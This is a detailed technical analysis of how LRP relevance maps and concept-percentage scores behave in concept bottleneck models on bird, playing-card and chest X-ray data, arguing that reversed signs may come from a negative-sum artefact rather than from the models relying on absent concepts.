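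The joint model also predicted a duck-like shape for the medium-sized bird, but there the concept got −5.0468. The two maps explain different species, so the weights differ and the sign could change too. Surprisingly, all the signs change together. In each of the eight maps, all the present concepts with any relevance have one sign and all the absent ones have the other. The switch comes at a predicted value of 0.5, where the raw score changes sign. In the sequential model's map of the merganser, a multi-coloured wing with a value of 0.4532 gets +0.0039, and a black nape with a value of 0.5885 gets −0.0068. LRP-0 would produce this split only if all the nonzero weights to the predicted class had the same sign, which would be strange for a layer that has to tell 200 species apart.

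Relevances as large as −5 arise because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In the joint model's map of the medium-sized bird, the positive relevances add up to about 43 and the negative ones to about −43. The sizes of the relevances in this map therefore can't be compared with those in the oriole's map, where the largest are below 0.3.

The sigmoid models' maps are less clear for the misclassified birds because the encoder's concept predictions are less certain. The joint model with a sigmoid misclassifies the herring gull as a Nashville warbler. It predicts yellow upperparts with a value of 0.4082, which counts as absent, but the concept still gets a relevance of +0.0532, more than half that of the top concept. A yellow belly with a value of 0.2623 gets +0.0256. The white belly, predicted present with a value of 0.604, gets zero relevance, although it might be expected to count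 against the warbler. Eight other present concepts also get zero, and no concept in the map has a negative relevance.

It is unclear how common the exception is. Furby and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the reversal doesn't happen for every test image but happens often enough to be noteworthy. Furby's thesis reports that it happens most of the time, but neither source gives a count.

### Sequential training with and without a sigmoid

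The label layers of the independent and sequential models differ in what they were trained on and in the values they receive, and either or both differences could explain the contrast between the models. The two joint models are closer to a controlled comparison, but in joint training a sigmoid can change the encoder as well as the label layer.

Furby's thesis adds the missing case, a sequential model with a sigmoid. The sigmoid can't affect how this model's encoder learns its concepts, and the label layer still learns from the encoder's predictions. If sequential training caused the reversal, this model should show it too.

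With a sigmoid, all three training methods give maps with red segments for present concepts and almost nothing elsewhere, as in the strips for the oriole. Both methods that Furby tried without a sigmoid give mostly reversed maps. The kind of value passed to the label layer therefore explains the reversal at least in part, and the training method doesn't. Accuracy doesn't explain it either, since the sequential model is more accurate with a sigmoid and the joint model is more accurate without one.

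### Playing cards

The 2023 paper left open whether the reversal was specific to the bird dataset, whose annotations often don't match the photograph. The thesis's playing-card dataset is a good test because its annotations are correct by construction. Each image shows three cards on a random background. The main versions have 52 concepts, one for each card in the deck, and the label is one of six Three Card Poker hands, from "high card" to "straight flush".

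Each version has 10,000 images. In one, a program draws the three cards at random, so some hands are very rare. Its training images include 5,191 high cards but only 20 straight flushes. Another version balances the hands. A third uses class-level concepts. It has only 11 cards, and each type of hand always contains the same three, so every flush is the four, six and nine of diamonds.

The models predict the cards with a concept accuracy of at least 99.87% and classify between 96.01% and 100% of hands correctly. In the models with a sigmoid, cards predicted as present get positive relevance and the others get almost none. In one joint model without a sigmoid, trained on the balanced hands, cards in the image get negative relevance and cards that aren't there get positive relevance.

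Poor annotations therefore can't be the general cause. The card models also have a ReLU in the label part, so the reversal isn't limited to label parts that are a single linear layer, though only one card model shows it.

With the cards, it is also harder to say what it would mean for a model to rely on a card's absence. There are always exactly three cards, so a list of the three present cards contains the same information as a list of the 49 absent ones, and a model could compute the hand from either.

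Furby also trained a network of the same shape without teaching it the concepts. Its middle layer is right about individual cards 50.25% of the time, which is about chance, and the network gets 67.14% of hands right. Relevance spreads over all 52 positions in its strip. This control shows what a strip looks like when its segments don't correspond to the named concepts.

### Chest X-rays

The third dataset, CheXpert, has 224,316 chest X-rays and 13 concepts. Twelve are pathologies, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs, and the other is the presence of a support device, such as a pacemaker. The label is "no findings", which is true when none of the pathologies is present. The encoder is a DenseNet-121 image network. All of these models use a sigmoid.

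In the maps for the X-ray models, nearly every concept has a positive score. Present concepts are dark red and absent ones light red, whereas absent concepts in the bird and card models with a sigmoid have almost no colour. Furby suggests that the X-ray models' lower accuracy may be the reason. On the original annotations, they get about 75% of concepts right, compared with about 96% for the bird models. The concept values in the thesis's appendix fit this explanation. For one X-ray, a joint model gives an enlarged heart a value of 0.16, lung opacity 0.32 and consolidation 0.39. All three count as absent, but their values are too far from zero to remove them from the calculation.

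The thesis doesn't state which output LRP started from, so it is unclear whether the red makes sense. If LRP started from the output for "there are findings", each possible pathology added to the score for disease, as one would expect. If it started from "no findings", each sign of disease raised the score for a healthy chest, which would be a serious fault or a sign of a problem with the labels. The thesis's sample image doesn't show which explanation is right. Its annotations include six pathologies, yet its label is "No Findings: True", contrary to the definition.

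### Overlap with the annotations

Strips for a few images could be unrepresentative, so Furby also computed an average over many. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here A is the set of concepts annotated as present, and B is the set of concepts whose relevance is at least 10% of the highest relevance for that image. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no concepts.

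Suppose the oriole's annotations match the predictions, so that A contains the 24 present concepts. In the independent model, the highest relevance is 0.0728, which puts the threshold at 0.0073. The lowest relevance among the present concepts is 0.0079, for a black eye, so all 24 exceed the threshold and the IoU is 1. In the sequential model with raw scores, only absent concepts have positive relevance, so the IoU is 0.

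For the models with a sigmoid, the averages over repeated training runs are:

| Dataset | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.781 |
| Cards, random | 0.991 | 0.935 | not trained |
| Cards, balanced hands | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.887 |
| Cards, class-level | 1.0 | 0.966 | 1.0 |
| X-rays, original annotations | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| X-rays, three concepts present | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.150 |
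| X-rays, four concepts present | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.219 |
| X-rays, five concepts present | 0.210 | 0.199 | 0.261 |

The last three rows are class-level versions of the X-ray data. Without a sigmoid, the scores are much lower: 0.102 for the sequential bird model, 0.248 for the joint bird model and 0.008 for the joint card model. The network that never learned the cards scores 0.057.

A uniformly red strip would score 3/52, or 0.058, because three of the 52 cards are present. The network that never learned the cards scores almost exactly the same. The joint card model scores far lower, at 0.008. Relevance unrelated to the cards in view wouldn't score so low, so this model's relevance must systematically avoid the present cards.

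In the same comparison for the X-rays, a uniformly red strip would score 0.23 on an image with three of the 13 concepts present, which is higher than the average score of any of the three models on that version. Furby expected low scores on this dataset because it is hard for the models to learn.

The bird scores also allow a rough estimate of how many maps have the usual signs. A reversed map scores about 0. A map with the usual signs might score about 0.8, like those of the sigmoid models, or about 0.55 if the merganser is typical, since 12 of its 22 present concepts pass the threshold. The sequential model's average of 0.102 would then mean that between an eighth and a fifth of its maps have the usual signs, and the joint model's average of 0.248 would mean that between a third and a half do. If this is right, such maps aren't rare, particularly in the joint model.

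The IoU counts relevance as correct only when it falls on concepts that are present. A model that sensibly ruled out a species because the bird had no wing stripes would get a lower score for doing so. A low score therefore shows that relevance doesn't match annotated presence, but the model may still be using its concepts well.

### How the authors interpret the maps

Furby and colleagues (2023) interpreted the signs of the relevance scores literally, writing that the two models without a sigmoid appear to have learned to prioritise the absence of concepts over their presence. They left open why absent concepts get positive relevance and whether this holds for concept bottleneck models in general.

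Furby's thesis is more definite. Furby identifies the sigmoid as the key difference and concludes that models without one use the absence of concepts to predict the label. Furby recommends training the two parts independently, or putting a sigmoid between them where independent training isn't suitable, so that the model uses the concepts that are present. A sentence following the IoU results advises against a sigmoid, but it contradicts the results, the discussion and the chapter's summary, so it is almost certainly a mistake.

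The evidence for using a sigmoid is much stronger than that for independent training. On the bird images, independent training beats sequential training by only 0.849 to 0.841 when both models have a sigmoid. On all four X-ray versions, another method has a higher IoU than independent training, although the thesis says independent models almost consistently have the highest.

It's also less certain that a sigmoid changes what the model relies on, because it removes the relevance of confidently absent concepts whatever the label layer has learned. Furby acknowledges that attribution methods explain predictions for existing images and can't show how a prediction would change if the input did. Neither work changed the concepts in these models to check whether the labels depended on the absent ones.

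*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the label layer's weights in a different kind of map. It cites the 2023 paper's finding about pixels and introduces a model that produces a heatmap for each concept along with its prediction. To explain a class, the method multiplies each concept's heatmap by that concept's weight to the class and adds up the results. A concept with a negative weight therefore lowers the total wherever its heatmap is positive. The combined map shows which parts of the image matter for the class, but it merges all the concepts, so a viewer can't read off a signed score for any one of them.

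## What does a concept's percentage contribution measure?

Besides the coloured strips, Furby and colleagues give each concept a percentage. They propose it as a measure of how important the concept was, so that a person can focus on the most influential concepts and decide which to correct. The formula compares the weight connecting the concept to the species with the weights of all the other concepts. In the independent model's table for the Baltimore oriole, "yellow underparts" has 6.933%, but this does not mean that the yellow underparts account for about 7% of the decision. With a linear label layer, the percentages for a species are the same for every photograph.

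### The concept value cancels

Furby's thesis gives the formula in two steps. The first divides the relevance $R_k$ of each concept by the concept's value $C_k$, and the second divides the result by the total over all concepts:

$$X_k = \frac{R_k}{C_k}, \qquad P_k = \frac{X_k}{\sum_n X_n}$$

Furby adapted this calculation from a 2020 method by Taylor and colleagues for models with two kinds of input, and gives no separate reason for dividing by the concept's value. Conservation would justify a simpler calculation, dividing each relevance by the starting relevance, because the relevances add up to it. The thesis says that conservation makes the percentages possible, but once each relevance is divided by a different number, the results no longer add up to anything LRP conserves, and only the second step makes them total 100%.

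On a linear label layer, LRP-0 gives concept k a relevance of $a_k w_{kc} R_c / z_c$, where $R_c$ is the starting relevance and $z_c$ is the class score. The value $C_k$ in Furby's formula is the same number as $a_k$, so

$$X_k = \frac{1}{a_k}\cdot\frac{a_k w_{kc}}{z_c}\,R_c = \frac{R_c}{z_c}\,w_{kc}, \qquad P_k = \frac{w_{kc}}{\sum_n w_{nc}}$$

The concept value cancels in the first step. The factor $R_c/z_c$ is the same for all concepts, so it cancels in the second. Only weights remain, and they don't change from one photograph to the next. (If a value is exactly zero, the first step is zero divided by zero and the percentage is undefined.)

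The invented label layer from earlier has weights of 2, 1, −1 and 1.5, which add up to 3.5. The table adds a second bird with a hooked bill and a blue crown but no yellow belly.

| Concept | Weight | First bird: value | Relevance | Second bird: value | Relevance | Percentage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 2 | 4 | +8 | −4 | −8 | 57% |
| Striped wing | 1 | 3 | +3 | 3 | +3 | 29% |
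| Hooked bill | −1 | −5 | +5 | 5 | −5 | −29% |
| Blue crown | 1.5 | −8 | −12 | 8 | +12 | 43% |

A concept's percentage has the same sign as its weight, as long as the weights add up to a positive number, so it can have the opposite sign to the concept's relevance. For the first bird, the missing blue crown lowered the class score by 12 points but has a percentage of +43%. The missing hooked bill raised the score by 5 points but has a percentage of −29%.

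### Checking the published tables

The independent model's percentages for the oriole resemble ordinary shares of relevance because the present concepts all have values close to 1, so dividing by those values changes little. Yellow underparts has a relevance of 0.0728 and a percentage of 6.933%, and every other present concept's percentage is also about 95% of its relevance.

The other 4.8% belongs to 14 concepts that the model predicted as absent. The largest share is 0.837% for "duck-like", even though its value and relevance are both printed as 0.0. The black eye, which the model predicted as present, has only 0.751%. The unrounded value and relevance of "duck-like" must be tiny but not zero, and dividing the relevance by the value gives the concept's weight, which is about an eighth of the weight for yellow underparts. "Duck-like" added almost nothing to the oriole's score on this photograph,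 but it would add slightly more than the black eye does if the model predicted it with full confidence.

Both works count 38 concepts as contributing to the classification, including the 14 absent ones, whose relevances together make up less than a thousandth of the total. The text and the table differ in their top three concepts and also in the percentages. The multi-coloured tail, which is in both lists, has 5.39% in the text and 6.27% in the table. The figures in the text may come from another training run.

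The sequential model, whose label layer receives raw scores, separates relevance from percentage more clearly. For the same oriole:

| Concept | Predicted | Relevance | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | present | −0.1877 | 5.833% |
| Striped wing | present | −0.1963 | 5.464% |
| Black under-tail | present | −0.2436 | 4.412% |
| Notched tail | present | −0.0680 | 2.830% |
| Brown forehead | absent | +0.1943 | 2.249% |

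Black under-tail has the largest relevance in this map but the third-largest percentage. Dividing relevance by percentage gives each concept's raw score, up to a common factor. Black under-tail's raw score is about 1.7 times that of yellow underparts, but the difference isn't visible in the printed table, which lists both as 1.0. Notched tail's relevance is about a third of brown forehead's in magnitude, but its percentage is higher.

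All these percentages are positive, although the relevances have both signs. In this map, present concepts have negative relevances and positive raw scores, and absent concepts have the reverse. Dividing one by the other always gives a negative number, and dividing that by the total, which is also negative, gives a positive percentage. The percentages therefore don't show the reversal seen in the strips. Yellow underparts and striped wing rank first and second in both the independent and the sequential model, even though one strip colours them red and the other blue.

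The joint model with raw scores allows a more exact check, because some of its printed values are far enough from 0 and 1 to convert back into raw scores. Yellow belly's printed value of 0.9978 corresponds to a raw score of about 6.1, and black upper tail's 0.0649 corresponds to about −2.7. Dividing their relevances, −0.2795 and +0.0530, by these raw scores gives −0.046 and −0.020. The result for black upper tail is 0.44 times the result for yellow belly, which matches the ratio of their printed percentages, 2.525% to 5.794%. Dividing by the printed values instead would make black upper tail appear nearly three times as important as yellow belly.

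None of the sixteen tables in the 2023 appendix contains a negative percentage. Under LRP-0, this again implies that all the nonzero weights to each predicted species have the same sign. The concept value also cancels under the positive-weights rule, where the percentage is a share of the positive weights only. The conclusion that percentages stay the same across photographs rests on the algebra. The tables can't directly confirm it, because no model assigns two of the four photographs to the same species.

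The percentages are most misleading when the model is unsure of its concepts. These four concepts have the highest percentages for the herring gull that the joint model with a sigmoid mistook for a Nashville warbler:

| Concept | Value | Relevance | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow wing | 0.2634 | +0.0367 | 7.529% |
| Multi-coloured back | 0.3738 | +0.0495 | 7.150% |
| Yellow upperparts | 0.4082 | +0.0532 | 7.034% |
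| Grey crown | 0.9432 | +0.0994 | 5.689% |

The model predicted the first three as absent. Someone trying to understand the mistake would start with the yellow wing, although the grey crown added 2.7 times as much to the warbler's score. The independent model classified the same bird as a California gull, and the highest percentage again went to a concept predicted as absent, a black upper tail with a value of 0.2412.

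### Other ways to calculate a share

A percentage that describes one prediction has to include the concept's value. It can be defined in at least three ways, and the results differ most when the positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

The simplest method is to divide each relevance by the class score. For the first invented bird, this gives 200% for yellow belly, 75% for striped wing, 125% for hooked bill and −300% for blue crown. These add up to 100%, but they aren't parts of a whole in the usual sense. A second method is to divide each relevance by the sum of their absolute values, which is 28 here, and keep the sign. The shares are then 29%, 11%, 18% and −43%. A third is to calculate shares separately for positive and negative relevances. Yellow belly then accounts for 50% of the 16 points in favour of the class, striped wing for 19% and hooked bill for 31%, while blue crown accounts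 for all 12 points against it.

Suppose the model becomes more confident that the bird has no blue crown, while the other three concepts keep their values. If the raw score for blue crown falls from −8 to −10.64, the class score falls from 4 to 0.04. If the raw score falls to −11, the class score becomes −0.5.

| Definition | Concept | Score 4 | Score 0.04 | Score −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furby's percentage | Yellow belly | 57% | 57% | 57% |
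| | Blue crown | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Share of class score | Yellow belly | 200% | 20,000% | −1,600% |
| | Blue crown | −300% | −39,900% | 3,300% |
| Share of total size, sign kept | Yellow belly | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| | Blue crown | −43% | −50% | −51% |
| Separate shares | Yellow belly | 50% of for | 50% of for | 50% of for |
| | Blue crown | 100% of against | 100% of against | 100% of against |

Yellow belly contributes 8 points throughout, but its share of the class score first becomes very large and then changes sign. Its share of total size hardly changes, which makes that measure the easiest to compare between images. However, a single share of total size doesn't show whether the positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. The separate shares are worse in this respect, because blue crown would still be "100% of against" if it had subtracted only 0.008 points. Printing the two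 totals, +16 and −12, next to the shares solves this in both cases.

In the joint raw-score model's published map of the medium-sized, duck-like bird, the positive and negative relevances total about 43 each and nearly cancel. The starting relevance was in effect 1, so the relevances in the appendix are already shares of the class score, with 1 meaning 100%.

| Concept | Share of class score | Share of total size | Separate share | Published percentage |
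|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium size | −575% | −7% | 13% of against | 4.0% |
| Duck-like shape | −505% | −6% | 12% of against | 6.9% |
| Grey throat | −488% | −6% | 11% of against | 8.2% |
| Yellow nape | +368% | +4% | 8% of for | 2.7% |

Medium size has the largest relevance in the map, but grey throat's published percentage is twice that of medium size. The three other definitions at least give the same order of concepts and the same sign for each one.

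Other recent methods keep the activation, the sign, or both. *CE-FAM* (2025), a method for explaining image classifiers, lists the concepts with the largest contributions by absolute size and keeps their signs. In its explanation of the class "indigo bunting", yellow has a large negative contribution, which makes sense because yellow is a trait of the goldfinch. A list of only positive contributions would have omitted it. The evaluation is qualitative because nobody has true concept contributions to compare with.

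*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models that also pass through a layer of concepts. There, a concept's contribution to a stretch of text is

$$\Gamma_i = \sum_t k_{i,t}\, K_i^{\top} W_{y_t}$$

The activation $k_{i,t}$ measures how active concept i is at position t, and $K_i^{\top} W_{y_t}$ acts as the weight from that concept to the word or word fragment the model produced there. The concept's contribution is again value times weight, added up over the text. Dividing each term by its activation would leave a number that depends only on the concept and the word. The method also calculates the contribution of a residual, the part of the output that its concepts don't explain. A bird model's bias could be listed separately in the same way.

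### What a share of the weights is good for

Furby's percentages describe what the label layer has learned about a species. In the invented example, 57% and 29% mean that a one-unit increase in the yellow belly's value adds twice as much to the score as the same increase in the striped wing's. The percentages can expose an odd rule before it causes a mistake. For example, a positive weight from "duck-like" to "Baltimore oriole" is worth investigating because an oriole has a perching bird's shape, and a relevance of 0.0 would not reveal that weight.

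Printing the weights themselves is simpler for this purpose. Percentages don't show whether a species has large or small weights overall, so they aren't comparable between species. They can also become extremely large, as shares of the class score can. If the hooked bill's weight were −4.4 instead of −1, the weights would add up to 0.1 and yellow belly would have a percentage of 2,000%. Even the weights need care when the scores are raw, because a concept whose raw scores run from −20 to 20 can affect the label much more than one with the same weight and a range of −2 to 2.

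A person choosing which concept to correct needs more than the percentages. Correcting a concept changes the score by the concept's weight times the change in its value, and a heavily weighted concept may already have the right value.

If the label part has a ReLU between two linear layers, the percentages do vary between images, because different images activate different hidden units. But they can also be undefined. In the earlier example with hidden units A and B, the first bird's relevances of 8, 12 and 0, divided by its values of 4, 3 and −5, give 2, 4 and 0, or 33%, 67% and 0%. The second bird's relevances of −4, 12 and −3, divided by its values of 4, 3 and 1, give −1, 4 and −3. These add up to zero, so the second bird's percentages are undefined, even though its class score is an ordinary 5.

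## Why did present concepts receive negative relevance?

Furby and colleagues took the reversed signs literally and concluded that the bird models without a sigmoid recognise a species mainly by the concepts it lacks (the absence explanation).

Another explanation fits their published tables better. The models may well have counted a yellow belly in favour of the Baltimore oriole, with the signs reversed because the program ignored negative weights and then divided by a negative sum. This negative-sum explanation is an inference from the printed numbers. It appears in neither the 2023 paper nor Furby's thesis, and it conflicts with the paper's statement that the label layer used LRP-0, so it needs good evidence.

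### What the absence explanation requires

Absent concepts do affect the class score when the label layer receives raw scores, so the absence explanation starts from a true premise. Under class-level annotation, a species' absent concepts identify it just as well as its present ones, so a linear layer could rely on either.

The present concepts are harder to explain. If the program really used LRP-0 and the oriole's class score was positive, a negative relevance for yellow belly means a negative weight, so a more clearly yellow belly would lower the oriole's score. In the sequential model, the striped wing, the black under-tail and the 17 other present concepts with nonzero relevance would also need negative weights, as would the 35 absent concepts with positive relevance. The layer would then have no positive weight to the oriole, and the score would be positive only because the absent concepts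 raised it more than the present ones lowered it.

It would be odd for training to produce 55 weights, none of them positive. Every oriole photograph has the label "yellow belly" and photographs of most other species don't, so raising the weight from yellow belly to oriole is an easy way to improve the predictions. A layer can still work without positive weights, because only the differences between the species' scores decide the label.

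This is odder still in the joint model with raw scores. For three of its four maps, all the weights to the predicted species would have to be negative or zero. The merganser map has the usual signs, so its weights would all have to be positive or zero. The same layer would have learned to recognise some species purely by the absence of concepts and the merganser purely by their presence.

### How a negative sum reverses a strip

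Suppose a program applies the positive-weights rule, which replaces negative weights with zero, to the four-concept layer from earlier. The hooked bill has a weight of −1 and drops out. The other terms are 8 for the yellow belly, 3 for the striped wing and −12 for the missing blue crown:

$$8 + 3 - 12 = -1$$

With a starting relevance of 1, dividing each term by this sum gives relevances of −8, −3, 0 and +12, which add up to 1.

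| Rule | Start | Yellow belly (present) | Striped wing (present) | Hooked bill (absent) | Blue crown (absent) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | +8 | +3 | +5 | −12 | 4 |
| LRP-0 | 1 | +2 | +0.75 | +1.25 | −3 | 1 |
| Positive weights | 1 | −8 | −3 | 0 | +12 | 1 |
| Positive weights | 4 | −32 | −12 | 0 | +48 | 4 |

The LRP-0 rows show what the layer computed. The positive-weights rows reverse the signs for the yellow belly, the striped wing and the blue crown, and omit the hooked bill, whose absence added 5. Someone who saw only the third row would conclude that the model predicted this class because the bird has no blue crown and despite its yellow belly.

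Conservation holds in every row, so checking the total won't detect the problem. Starting from the class score (last row) doesn't help either, because it multiplies every relevance by 4 without changing its sign.

The problem can't arise when the inputs are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU or a sigmoid, because a sum of non-negative inputs times non-negative weights is never below zero. Samek and colleagues state that the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume positive inputs, but a program will usually run on raw scores without an error. The documentation for *TorchLRP*, a software library that Furby and colleagues cite, includes a note that the library's alpha-beta rules ignore biases, but no warning about negative inputs or denominators.

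The small ε that some rules add to the denominator does not protect against reversed signs. Suppose ε is 0.1. If the rule uses ε to move the denominator away from zero, −1 becomes −1.1 and the signs stay reversed. The formula in TU Berlin's tutorial adds ε even when the sum is negative, so a sum of −0.05 becomes +0.05 and every sign changes.

LRP-0 can also divide by a negative class score. If the starting relevance is 1, each concept's relevance then has the opposite sign to its contribution. For example, a bias of −6 would lower the invented bird's score from 4 to −2, and LRP-0 would return −4, −1.5, −2.5 and +6 for the four concepts. The hooked bill and the blue crown are both absent, but they get opposite signs because their weights have opposite signs. A negative class score alone therefore can't produce the published maps, in which all absent concepts with nonzero relevance share one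 sign.

### What the tables show

The relevances in each published table add up to about 1, so LRP started from 1 rather than the class score. The usage example in *TorchLRP* also starts from 1, because it begins the backward pass directly at the chosen class output. Captum's scaling gives the same total, so we can't tell from the total which program produced the tables.

The zeros are stronger evidence. In the sequential model's oriole table, 57 of the 112 concepts have a relevance and percentage of zero, as do 54 in the joint raw-score model's table. Rounding is an unlikely cause. The sequential table gives percentages to three decimal places, and the smallest nonzero one is 0.017%. If the 57 zeros were just small values rounded down, some concepts should have percentages between 0 and 0.017%. LRP-0 would give these zeros only if each concept's weight were exactly zero, whereas a rule that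 replaces negative weights with zero could easily give half the concepts zero relevance.

The same rule explains why none of the sixteen tables has a negative percentage. Each percentage is a share of the weights, and no share can be negative once the program has discarded every negative weight.

Other rules share some, but not all, of these features. The comparison below assumes an ordinary trained layer with both positive and negative weights, raw concept scores, and a starting relevance of 1.

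| Rule | About half the relevances exactly zero | Present concepts never differ in sign | Some relevances negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 or epsilon | no | no | yes |
| Gamma, small γ | no | no | yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | no | no | yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Positive weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Published raw-score maps | yes | yes | yes |

The tables can't directly show that the remaining weights are positive, because changing the sign of every weight would also change the sign of the sum in the denominator and leave the relevances the same. A program that kept only the negative weights would produce the same strips.

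The concepts with nonzero relevance are more likely to have positive weights than negative ones, because present concepts keep their relevance more often than absent concepts. In the sequential model's oriole map, 20 of the 24 present concepts (83%) have nonzero relevance, compared with 35 of the 88 absent ones (40%). In the independent model, all 24 present concepts do, but only 14 of the 88 absent ones. Training a layer to recognise orioles should produce positive weights for most of the features orioles have, and is less likely to do so for features they lack. If the concepts with nonzero relevance had negative weights instead, nearly all the features typical of an oriole would lower its score in both models.

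The models with a sigmoid also gave some concepts a suspicious relevance of zero. When the independent model classified the herring gull as a California gull, it predicted a solid belly pattern (0.9886), but the concept got zero relevance. In the joint model's map of the merganser, a black eye (0.952) and white underparts (0.8598) also got zero relevance. Negative weights would explain all three zeros under the positive-weights rule.

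### Why the whole strip flips together

Under the positive-weights rule, every concept's term is divided by the same sum of terms. With raw scores, present concepts have positive terms and absent ones have negative terms. The sum is positive and the strip has the usual signs as long as the present concepts outweigh the absent ones. When the absent concepts outweigh them, the sum is negative and every nonzero relevance changes sign.

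This can happen after a very small change. In the next table, the invented bird becomes steadily less likely to have a blue crown, while the other three concepts keep their raw scores.

| Blue crown: raw score | As a sigmoid output | Class score | Sum of positive-weight terms | Yellow belly | Striped wing | Blue crown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 10 | 5 | +1.6 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| −7 | 0.0009 | 5.5 | 0.5 | +16 | +6 | −21 |
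| −8 | 0.0003 | 4 | −1 | −8 | −3 | +12 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −0.75 | +3.75 |

Between the second and third rows, the predicted probability of a blue crown, already close to zero, falls slightly further. The class score falls by 1.5 points, and the relevance of the yellow belly goes from +16 to −8. Under LRP-0, starting from the class score, its relevance would be +8 in all four rows.

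The relevances are largest just before and just after the flip, because the sum is then close to zero. Totals for the eight published raw-score maps show how close each one came:

| Photograph | Model | Total for present concepts | Total for absent concepts | Size of absent total relative to present total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriole | Sequential | −2.03 | +3.03 | 1.5 |
| Oriole | Joint | −2.5 | +3.5 | 1.4 |
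| Duck-like bird | Sequential | −2.0 | +3.0 | 1.5 |
| Duck-like bird | Joint | about −43 | about +43 | just over 1 |
| Herring gull | Sequential | −1.49 | +2.49 | 1.7 |
| Herring gull | Joint | −0.55 | +1.55 | 2.8 |
| Hooded merganser | Sequential | −0.86 | +1.86 | 2.2 |
| Hooded merganser | Joint | +8.6 | −7.6 | 0.9 |

The last map is the only one in which the present concepts outweigh the absent ones, and it is also the only one with the usual signs. For the duck-like bird, the joint model was close to the point where the signs flip.

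The merganser's map depends on a single concept, duck-like shape, whose relevance of +2.2956 is greater than the sum of 1. If that concept's raw score were zero and everything else stayed the same, the sum would fall to about −1.3, and the relevance of the other 21 present concepts would turn negative.

The relevances and percentages in the table imply that the raw score for duck-like shape was about 13.7. Lowering it to just under about 7.7 would be enough to reverse the strip. A sigmoid turns 13.7 into 1.0000 and 7.7 into 0.9995, so a viewer comparing the printed concept values would hardly notice the difference.

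The absent concepts usually have a larger combined effect than the present ones, and not simply because there are more of them. In the sequential model's oriole table, the present concepts hold about 52% of the remaining weight, but the weighted average raw score of the absent concepts is about 1.6 times as large in magnitude. The encoder predicts the oriole's absent concepts with more confidence than its present ones, perhaps because most concepts are absent from most of the training photographs.

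This explanation also fits the reversed playing-card model, although its label part has a ReLU between two layers. Each image has three present cards and 49 absent ones. A hidden unit can be active because absent cards with negative weights made its total positive. The positive-weights rule removes those terms, and the sum of the remaining terms can easily be negative. When it is, the unit passes its relevance down with the signs reversed.

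### What the models may have done with absent concepts

If the negative-sum explanation is right, the signs in a reversed bird map are opposite to those of the concepts' actual contributions to the class score. In the sequential model, this would mean that the yellow belly, with a relevance of −0.1321, raised the oriole's score and the missing blue crown, at +0.1872, lowered it.

The positive-weights rule discards absent concepts with negative weights, whose absence supports the label, like the missing hooked bill. In the sequential model's map of the oriole, they would be among the 53 absent concepts with zero relevance, so zero relevance doesn't mean that the model ignored these concepts.

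Furby and colleagues could therefore be right that the models rely heavily on absent concepts, but their maps would be poor evidence for it. The absent concepts shown in red would be those that counted against the oriole, and those that counted in its favour would have no colour.

### What the sigmoid maps leave out

Furby and colleagues concluded from the tidy maps of the models with a sigmoid that these models use only the concepts predicted as present. But if the program used the positive-weights rule, it would have drawn nearly the same kind of map whatever the label layer had learned.

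Sigmoid outputs and the remaining weights are never negative, so no concept can get negative relevance. Concepts that the model confidently predicts to be absent get almost no relevance. A present concept with a negative weight gets exactly zero, so the map cannot show that a concept in the bird counted against the predicted species.

Suppose the invented label layer receives 1 for yellow belly, striped wing and hooked bill, and 0 for blue crown. Only the weight of the hooked bill changes in the next table.

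| Weight of hooked bill | Class score | Contribution of hooked bill | Yellow belly on the map | Striped wing on the map | Hooked bill on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | +0.67 | +0.33 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | +0.67 | +0.33 | 0 |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | −2.9 | +0.67 | +0.33 | 0 |

The three maps are identical, although the hooked bill hardly matters in the first case and cancels almost all the evidence for the class in the last. Each time, a viewer would see two red segments and no sign of conflicting evidence.

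Setting negative relevance to zero could hide the most useful information about a mistake. When the joint model with a sigmoid misclassified the herring gull as a Nashville warbler, the white breast (value 0.7545), white throat (0.6759) and white belly all received zero relevance. If these concepts had negative weights, the map left out something a person checking the label would want to know, that the model had detected white underparts and that they counted against the warbler.

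Positive-only maps still show which concepts raised the class score. For sigmoid models, they also show the relative size of those contributions, because the positive-weights rule and LRP-0 give the same relevance ratio between any two concepts with positive weights. If one red segment has twice the relevance of another, its concept added twice as much to the score. The maps don't show how much other concepts lowered the score, or how close another species came to scoring higher.

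The same limitation may explain why almost every concept is red in the chest X-ray maps. With sigmoid outputs and the positive-weights rule in both label layers, signs of disease couldn't get negative relevance even when LRP started from "no findings". The maps would be mostly red whichever output LRP started from, so we couldn't tell from the colour whether the model treated an enlarged heart as evidence of disease or of health. This assumes that the X-ray maps used the same rule as the bird maps, which we can't confirm from their colours alone.

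The limitation also weakens the case for adding a sigmoid to make a model rely on present concepts. Negative relevance would disappear because of the rule, so its disappearance couldn't show that present concepts had stopped lowering a species' score.

### What remains unproved

The most obvious objection to the negative-sum explanation is that the paper names LRP-0. The explanation is right only if the program used a different rule from the one Furby and colleagues intended, and the tables don't show how that would have happened.

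The *TorchLRP* documentation lists an epsilon rule with ε fixed at 0.1, a gamma rule with γ fixed at 0.1, and the two alpha-beta settings, but not plain LRP-0. None of these rules, as normally defined, would produce the published raw-score maps. The library's usage example applies one rule to a whole model, whereas Furby and colleagues used three rules in different layers of the bird encoder. In their acknowledgements, they thank a colleague for "guidance on adding LRP capabilities to the models", so they may have written or adapted some of the code themselves.

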